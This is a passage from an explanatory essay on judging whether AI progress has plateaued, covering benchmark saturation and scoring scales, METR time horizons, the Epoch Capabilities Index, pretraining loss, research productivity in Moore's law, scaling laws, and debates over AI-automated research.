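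Both descriptions are defensible, because reinforcement learning is a new method within an old paradigm. One way to choose between them before the results come in is to ask whether the claimed cause of the ceiling also limits the new method. If it does, the method belongs on the old curve, and its success refutes the claim. Otherwise, the method starts a new curve, and the claim could still be true even if the method succeeds.

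Sutskever expected pretraining to reach a limit because of a shortage of text. Reinforcement learning does not depend on a growing supply of internet text, so it counts as a new curve, and better reasoning models would not show that he was wrong about pretraining. Marcus expected a limit because he thought neural networks need help from symbolic programs. A network trained by reinforcement learning is still a neural network, so it belongs to the same curve here, and large gains would count against his claim. He would also need to say beforehand how to classify a network that writes and runs a conventional program, because otherwise either side could claim its success as a victory.

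This rule works less well when the cause only partly limits the new method, as the voltage problem did with extra cores. It cannot help when someone points to a flattening graph without giving a cause. In both cases, the person making the claim has to list the technology's defining features in advance and count a change to any of them as a departure from that technology.

Methods can also interact, which makes it hard to judge one in isolation. Suppose a model scores 40 on some test. Better pretraining alone raises the score to 42, better reinforcement learning alone raises it to 60, and the two together raise it to 75. Better pretraining therefore adds 2 points with the old reinforcement learning and 15 with the new. Anyone who tested it only with the old reinforcement learning would have dismissed it. A claim about one method should therefore specify the other methods that developers will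 use with it.

### Paradigms that are too broad to exhaust

A critic could object that anyone can defend a paradigm by defining it broadly enough. If "deep learning" means any computer program that learns, almost every future success in AI will count as deep learning. Similarly, a sceptic can nearly always find some narrow technology, such as one size of disk drive, that has stopped improving.

The objection is right about definitions that exclude nothing. A simple check is to ask a paradigm's defenders to name a plausible rival outside it. Defenders of deep learning could name a system whose abilities come mainly from hand-written rules. If they can't name any rival, "not exhausted" is true by definition and is no help in deciding what to fund.

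A broad definition is sometimes justified, because a broad paradigm tends to last longer than its parts. Engineers can replace a part that has reached its limit. How broadly to define the technology should depend on the decision at hand. A laboratory dividing its computers between pretraining and reinforcement learning needs to judge each method separately, because knowing that deep learning as a whole has room to improve would not help it choose. A student deciding whether to specialize in neural networks can largely ignore a stall in either method if the other is still improving.

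## Choosing a measure of performance

Two people judging the same technology can disagree about whether it has stalled because they measure its performance differently. A badly chosen measure can flatten while the technology keeps improving, or keep rising after the technology has stopped improving.

### Scores with a maximum

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model starts at 50% and its developers halve its errors every year. The score will flatten as it approaches 100%, even though their progress never slows.

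| Year | Correct | Gain in points | Correct answers per error | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 75% | 25 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 15 | 2.71 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 3.1 | 31 | 3.43 | 0.73 |

The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of the number of correct answers per error. If p is the share of correct answers,

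log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In raw points, each year's gain is half the previous one, so a graph would look like the top of an S-curve. Analysts often take the logarithm of a growing quantity, but here that makes the slowdown look even sharper, because the score grows by 50% in the first year and only 3% in the fourth. On the log-odds scale, the yearly gain shrinks a little and then settles near 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The number of correct answers per error more than doubles every year, which looks like explosive growth.

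The right scale depends on how people use the answers. If someone checks every answer and correcting an error always takes ten minutes, the raw score is appropriate, because the fourth year's improvement saves much less work than the first year's. But if a job has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets 87.5% of steps right finishes about 0.1% of jobs, assuming errors are independent. At 93.75% it finishes 4%, and at 96.9% it finishes 20%, so the model becomes useful for these jobs during the years when its raw score flattens.

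Log-odds can also exaggerate progress. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about as much log-odds as going from 50% to 91%, but many users would never notice the first improvement.

Changing the scale also can't correct errors in the test. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of the questions, a perfect model scores 96%. The yearly gains in log-odds in the example above then become 1.02, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.39, and the technology appears to be nearing exhaustion even though the slowdown comes entirely from errors in the answer key.

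A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this tends to happen within one to three years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% sixteen months later. On OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult competition for high-school students, GPT-4 scored 1%, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. A chart of GSM8K scores would have shown almost none of that improvement.

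By then, scores on the competition test were also nearing the maximum. Between o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5, the score rose only 7 points, from 84% to 91%. On FrontierMath, a harder set of problems, the score rose 17 points, from 10% to 27%.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

A scoring rule can also make steady improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

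Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. Raising p in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9 gives scores of 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%, so the score stays near zero and then rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

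When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the jumps in performance became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

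Some of the sudden jumps in language models' test scores are probably real rather than effects of the scoring rule, although the original evidence for many of them was weak. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring rules that register small improvements.

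The flat stretch before a jump matters most for judging a plateau. In the ten-part example, models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 differ a lot in skill but score only 0.1% and 2.8%. On a 50-question test, both could easily score zero. So a run of scores near zero on an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence that progress has stopped.

### How a measure can hide a plateau

Researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which they usually design so that current models fail most questions and somewhat better models would pass more. Scores on almost any new benchmark therefore start low and rise. Someone who looks only at the newest benchmark will see rapid progress whether the models have improved a lot or a little. Running old and new models on the same tests shows more accurately how much they have improved.

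Selective reporting can make chance variation look like progress. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 benchmarks. The new model is no better, but chance shifts each result with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five most favourable results, the average reported gain will be about 2.4 points.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. If a model would answer 60% of new questions of the same difficulty correctly but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60, or 72%, which is 12 points higher than it would score on new questions.

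Composite scores have a different weakness. Gains on easy tests can outweigh a lack of progress on a hard one. If three tests rise from 40% to 70% while a fourth stays at 5%, the average rises from 31% to 54%. A composite can also hide which skill improved. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra owed its lead to maths, where it scored 170. In software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 167, so a software firm that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose.

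### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do without supervision, measures them by the length of the tasks they complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The scale has no built-in maximum, because there is always a longer task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI agent (a model with tools, such as the ability to run programs) six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

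probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.7. The curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is about 30 minutes.

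The curve is only an average. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can work on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

To locate the 50% point reliably, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it usually completes, but it has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists 228 tasks in the 2026 set. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. The other 26 have estimated times. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, one or two extra successes or a poor estimate of how long a task would take a person can move the model's horizon by many hours.

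In May 2026, METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that spring, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If measured time horizons flattened above 16 hours on this task set, the shortage of long tasks would be a better explanation than a limit of the models.

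The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress seems to be. When METR moved from its earlier set of 170 tasks to the new one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With recent models rated higher and older ones lower, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI agent can do a professional's daily work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times also resemble those of a new contractor who doesn't know the project.

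### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

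A model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty (D) equals the model's capability (C). The log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D), so on any one benchmark the index is a stretched and shifted log-odds scale.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. Model A took only the easy one and scored 50%. Model B scored 88% on the easy one, which is a log-odds of 2 and puts it 10 points above A. Model B also scored 12% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B. If Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it is 20 points above A. One release of the index linked 147 models this way, using 1,123 results from 39 benchmarks.

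The zero and the size of a point on Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

That conversion is only approximate. GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which implies a time horizon 27 times as long, but METR's estimates of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 differ 61-fold. The conversion still explains why the two measures can look so different on a graph, because if the index rose in a straight line, the time horizon would keep doubling.

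Epoch AI describes the index as "saturation-proof", but this is true only while some of the benchmarks remain hard for the best models. With a slope of 0.2, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points to a model's index score, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. If every benchmark were nearly saturated, a few incorrectly marked questions could change a model's index score by several points.

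The distances between models also depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same type of curve. A different type of curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. It would probably leave their order much the same, so the index is more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for detecting whether progress has slightly sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI publishes uncertainty ranges, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that puts them on a firmer basis. But these ranges cannot show whether the benchmarks measure what users care about.

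### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Pretraining loss avoids many of the problems of benchmarks because developers can keep measuring it on the same text for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure of progress. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training.

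Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his figures. The last column of the table adds the public scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
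|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

Measured by loss, progress from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 had practically stopped, with an improvement of 0.002 in eleven months. On Anthropic's index, the same models gained 22 points. On Epoch AI's index, progress accelerated sharply, from a gain of 2.6 points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to a gain of 18.3 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3.

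The two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, but it scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index.

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the disagreement. Developers measure pretraining loss before that stage begins, so the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from it. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to this training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

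Lower loss is still valuable. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan's comparison has some weaknesses. It rests on a few models that illustrate his point well, he works for a competitor of OpenAI, and his index is not public. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added mostly internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, Epoch AI's public scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order with similar gaps. This supports Kaplan's comparison, but the support is not fully independent because Anthropic's version includes much of Epoch AI's public data.

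In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). For these models, tracking only loss would have missed about half the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

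Loss is also hard to use for comparing companies. Each company measures it on its own data, so only the shapes of two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A company can also change its measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test.

### Choosing before the results are in

Anyone judging a possible plateau should choose the measures before looking at the results, because they can nearly always find one that has flattened and another that has not. When Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for a recent acceleration, it found strong evidence in three. Someone who chose a measure after seeing those results could have used the fourth to argue that progress had not accelerated.

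An analyst should also choose a scale and the range in which each measure works. The scale matters because repeated halving of the error rate can look like a plateau in percentage points and steady progress in log-odds. For the range, an analyst might decide, for example, not to count changes above 95% on a benchmark or above 16 hours on METR's 2026 task set as evidence for or against a plateau.

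At least one measure, such as a time horizon or a capability index, should have no built-in maximum. Even then, the analyst should check that the latest models still fail many of the underlying tasks. Rerunning a few old models on the current tests will show whether a change in the graph comes from the models or from a change of tests.

At least one other measure should track what users need. A software firm could count how many AI-written changes its engineers accept without corrections, and how many hours they spend fixing the others. These figures are noisy and have a maximum, so they work best alongside a measure that has none. If the capability index keeps rising while the firm's repair hours stay the same, the technology is not exhausted, but its recent improvements are of little use to that firm.

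## Measuring progress against effort instead of time

Even a well-chosen measure of performance can mislead when plotted only against time, because growing budgets can hide falling returns. When budgets stop growing, progress slows, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

### How growing effort hides falling returns

Suppose that performance P rises with the logarithm of total effort E, and that effort grows exponentially:

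P = a + b ln E

E = E0 × e^(gt)

Here a and b are constants, E0 is the effort at the start, g is the growth rate of effort and t is time. The second formula means that ln E = ln E0 + gt. Putting this into the first gives

P = (a + b ln E0) + bgt

The part in brackets is constant, so performance against time is a straight line with slope bg. But the gain from one more unit of effort is b/E, which shrinks as fast as effort grows. The slope depends on both the technology (b) and how fast the budget grows (g), and a chart against time doesn't show how much each contributes.

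A hypothetical technology gains 10 performance points whenever total spending on it doubles. The total doubles every year for ten years, from $1 million to $1,024 million, so performance rises by 10 points every year. The first 10 points cost $1 million and the last 10 cost $512 million. The developers then hold their annual spending at $512 million.

| Year | Spending in the year ($ million) | Total spending ($ million) | Gain (points) |
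|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 256 | 512 | 10 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 11 | 512 | 1,536 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 512 | 2,048 | 4.2 |
| 13 | 512 | 2,560 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 512 | 3,072 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 512 | 3,584 | 2.2 |

The values grow logarithmically, so they have no upper limit, even though the last five rows look like the top of an S-curve. Doubling the total again would still add 10 points, as each earlier doubling did.

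### The research effort behind Moore's law

The best-known measurement of this effect concerns Moore's law in its original form, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their working paper of the same title (2017) gives the details. They defined

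research productivity = growth rate of performance / effective number of researchers

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the growth rate to be a constant 35% a year. It measures effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. For firms that also made other things, it uses their patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. It then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This converts the spending into the number of researchers it could have hired, so a general rise in salaries does not count as extra effort.

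Effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending gave falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel gave a 347-fold fall, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

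Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise in other fields. For medicine they counted new drugs or years of life saved instead of percentage growth.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
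| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |

The declines were not always steady. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, as it would on an S-curve. Productivity in drug discovery fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

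A fast yearly decline in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that a field is running out of improvements. Bloom and colleagues also calculated the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in performance, which they call β. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while density grew 35% a year, so β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density reduced research productivity by only 13%. β is 3.4 for the whole economy and 7.2 for corn seeds. Chips had much milder diminishing returns than either, but their research productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

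β is therefore more useful than the yearly decline for judging exhaustion. It also helps predict how slower budget growth would affect progress. In the simplest model that fits these findings, the growth rate of performance eventually equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. With effort growing 7% a year and a β of 0.2, density grows 35% a year. If effort grew only 3.5% a year, density growth would eventually fall to 17.5%, and the doubling time would rise from two years to four. An observer who saw only the density figures could easily mistake this slowdown for a physical limit.

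### Disputes over the measure

These results depend on measuring improvement as a percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose 64,197-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far larger step than the first doubling.

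Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 18-fold fall measures how much harder it has become to sustain exponential growth, and Bloom and colleagues say that a title describing this would have been more accurate for their paper. It is the right measure for a chipmaker whose customers expect each generation to be twice as good as the last, but it does not show that chip research had become unproductive in absolute terms.

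Whether progress is measured in percentage growth or in bushels added matters much less for corn. According to Guzey and colleagues, crop yields grew linearly, so percentage growth would have fallen even if researchers had added the same number of bushels every year. That accounts for only a small part of the 52-fold fall in research productivity. Research effort rose 23-fold, so even if the yearly gain stayed constant, each researcher added about 1/23 as many bushels.

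Another objection is that performance in use depends on more than research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who don't buy better seeds, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or find them risky. Yields would then stagnate even though the research had succeeded. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measured ideas by patents and found that average patents per unit of research input had been increasing.

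This is a serious objection to the claim that ideas in general are running out. It is weaker when applied to a single technology judged by its best products, because a chip's transistor count does not depend on how many people buy it. A patent count also can't show where a technology is on an S-curve, since ten patents may cover ten tiny improvements.

### Scaling laws

In AI, developers have unusually precise estimates of what extra effort buys. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how pretraining loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, it often takes the form

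loss = floor + k × C^(−s)

where C is training compute and k and s are constants. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Suppose that s is 0.05, which is close to the figure that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million times the compute.

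How fast the loss falls over time depends on how fast compute grows.

| Growth of training compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 6.7% | 10 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.5% | 15 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.0% | 34 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same technology with the same scaling law. If a developer moved from the top row to the bottom one, its pretraining progress would slow by more than two thirds, and outsiders who could see only the dates of its models might well conclude that pretraining had plateaued.

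These figures are sensitive to s. Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a separate floor, so their exponent describes the whole loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did fit one, and their formula implies an s of about 0.15 for the reducible part. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and about 100 times the compute halves it. Slower spending would still slow progress just as much in proportion, cutting the yearly fall from 19% to 6%.

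Scaling laws are fitted to past results. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as highly predictive over a limited range but notes that simple ones sometimes break down.

### How fast effort is growing in AI

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year over the last decade. Investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Multiplying these gives 3.75-fold growth a year, close to the observed rate.

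The 1.5-fold row of the table is therefore a realistic picture of what would happen if investment stayed flat and extra compute came only from cheaper hardware. Investors could cause this by themselves, whether or not power, chips or data ran short.

Research staff have grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and that headcount across AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

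If AI methods improved at a steady percentage rate while staff grew 2.3-fold a year, then by the measure that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips, research productivity in AI fell by 57% a year, compared with 6.8% for chips. Yet AI models improved enormously over the same period. Part of the explanation is that headcount is a crude measure of research effort, since many of the new employees do no research. But a fall in research productivity is also weak evidence of exhaustion when a field is hiring this quickly.

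### Separating more compute from better methods

Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods, which get the same performance from less compute. Researchers often combine the two into effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed with the old methods. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement in methods at 3-fold to 6-fold a year. With the lower figure, effective compute grows by

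1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25-fold a year

which they round down to 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 45% of that growth, and with the higher figure they account for 58%. An estimate by Whitfill and colleagues (2025), which Tadepalli uses, similarly attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better methods.

If investment stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. With an s of 0.05, the reducible loss would then fall by 7.2% a year instead of 11.4%.

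However, it is doubtful that methods would keep improving at the same rate. Tadepalli describes work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in methods comes from having more compute to use them with, and it would slow if growth in compute slowed.

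Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, divided improvements in methods into better data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

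The text changed a great deal in those years. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a program trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them. The product is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The table compares this with the other estimates, all converted to yearly rates.

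| What the estimate covers | Period | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Compute to pretrain a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Data and model recipes, in small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Only the gains that do not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |

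Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 operations of training compute, which is tiny by commercial standards. This probably makes data look more important than it is for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, and bad text degrades it more. As Patel and Han explain, many changes to the models were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing crashes or saving memory. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit.

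If data is the main source of progress, further progress depends partly on whether model-written text can add to the supply, because developers can filter a fixed collection only so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether it can, and they had no particular reason to think it would fail.

### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the AI scaling laws show extremely poor returns, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In his view, investors and developers misread the laws as proof that scaling works, and AI improved quickly because companies increased their spending at an extraordinary rate that can't continue for long.

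The arithmetic is right for an exponent of 0.05. Six more tenfold increases in compute would turn a $1 billion training run into a $1 quadrillion one at constant prices. That is several times the yearly output of the world economy, so more compute alone can't realistically be expected to halve the loss. If the exponent is 0.15 and the loss has a separate floor, however, halving the reducible part would take far less compute.

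Small reductions in loss can matter a lot, because loss is an average per token and its effects multiply over a long text. If a model's loss on a 1,000-token text falls by 0.01, the probability it assigns to that text rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

That doesn't make the model 22,000 times as useful, so it is better to look at abilities directly. GPT-4.5's loss was only about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 8.8 points higher on Epoch AI's index. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of task length, that corresponds to tasks more than three times as long. This is only one pair of models, and they may have differed in other ways, but it shows that a percentage change in loss is a poor guide to what users gain.

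Poor returns are also different from exhaustion. Under a scaling law of this kind, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible loss, whether it is the first or the tenth. The curve has no inflection point to mark the start of exhaustion. Ord's argument therefore shows that pretraining can become unaffordable while it still works, not that it is exhausted. The difference may not matter much to a company deciding what to fund, but it affects which remedies are available. Cheaper chips or better methods can make scaling affordable again, but they cannot raise a true limit on performance.

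### When AI supplies the research effort

Ord's argument assumes people have to pay for ever more effort. If AI systems can do AI research, progress in AI might supply some of that effort. Whether this would offset diminishing returns is disputed.

Tadepalli models the question with two quantities. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

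The condition for efficiency is

growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and cumulative research effort by 0.86, both on a continuous logarithmic scale. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Since doubling efficiency is like doubling the number of AI researchers, this gain is slightly more than enough to produce the next doubling of effort. If the ratio were 0.8, a doubling of effort would raise efficiency only 1.7-fold, and each round of gains would be weaker than the last.

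For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The corresponding ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain.

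Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. If we count only the gains that do not depend on scale, efficiency grows at 0.09 a year and the ratio drops to about 0.1. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If AI researchers had plenty of ideas but had to wait for chips to test them, progress would be slower than the model implies.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he adds that running many AI agents in parallel speeds up work but does much less to solve harder problems. In one of his examples, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which works out to about 7% more experiments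 for each doubling of tokens.

The ratio is striking, but the number of experiments is not the same as progress. Agents might help researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones. A shortage of chips could also have kept the number down. Naam acknowledges that better data could change his conclusion and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A feedback loop can accelerate progress without causing runaway growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. This condition is hard to meet because training and testing a new model both take time. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting it.

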